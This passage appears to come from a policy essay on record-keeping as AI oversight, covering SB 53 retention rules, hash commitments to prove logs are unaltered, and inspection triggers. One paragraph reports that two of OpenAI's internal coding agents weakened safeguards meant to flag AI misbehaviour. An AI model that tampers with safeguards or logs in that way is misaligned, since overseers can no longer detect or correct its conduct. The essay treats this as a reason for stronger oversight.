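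A duty to keep records is the cheapest oversight design, and the others depend on it. Under SB 53, a company that blacks out part of a safety document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to keep records of the experiments behind it. Drug rules have a similar gap. If a formal animal safety study never leads to an application, American rules let the laboratory discard the records two years after the study ends. This applies to many failed compounds, whose records might have warned other companies.

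Companies could also prove that they haven't rewritten their logs. Each day, a computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the log and send it to an outside body. Changing even one character of the log would change the code, so an inspector could later recalculate it and compare the two. The code would reveal nothing about the experiments, but it couldn't show whether a company had failed to record something.

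AI agents, as well as dishonest employees, might tamper with records. EconoTimes, citing an October incident report from OpenAI, reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems. Logs of agents' actions should therefore be stored where the agents can't edit them.

Under a longer duty, companies may write down less if they expect a regulator or a court to read their records. Letting only inspectors bound by confidentiality see the records would reduce that incentive. A law could also allow inspections only after a specific event, such as a model passing a company's early-warning threshold. But METR and Anthropic read the same private report and disagreed about whether that had happened, so the company shouldn't be the only one to decide.
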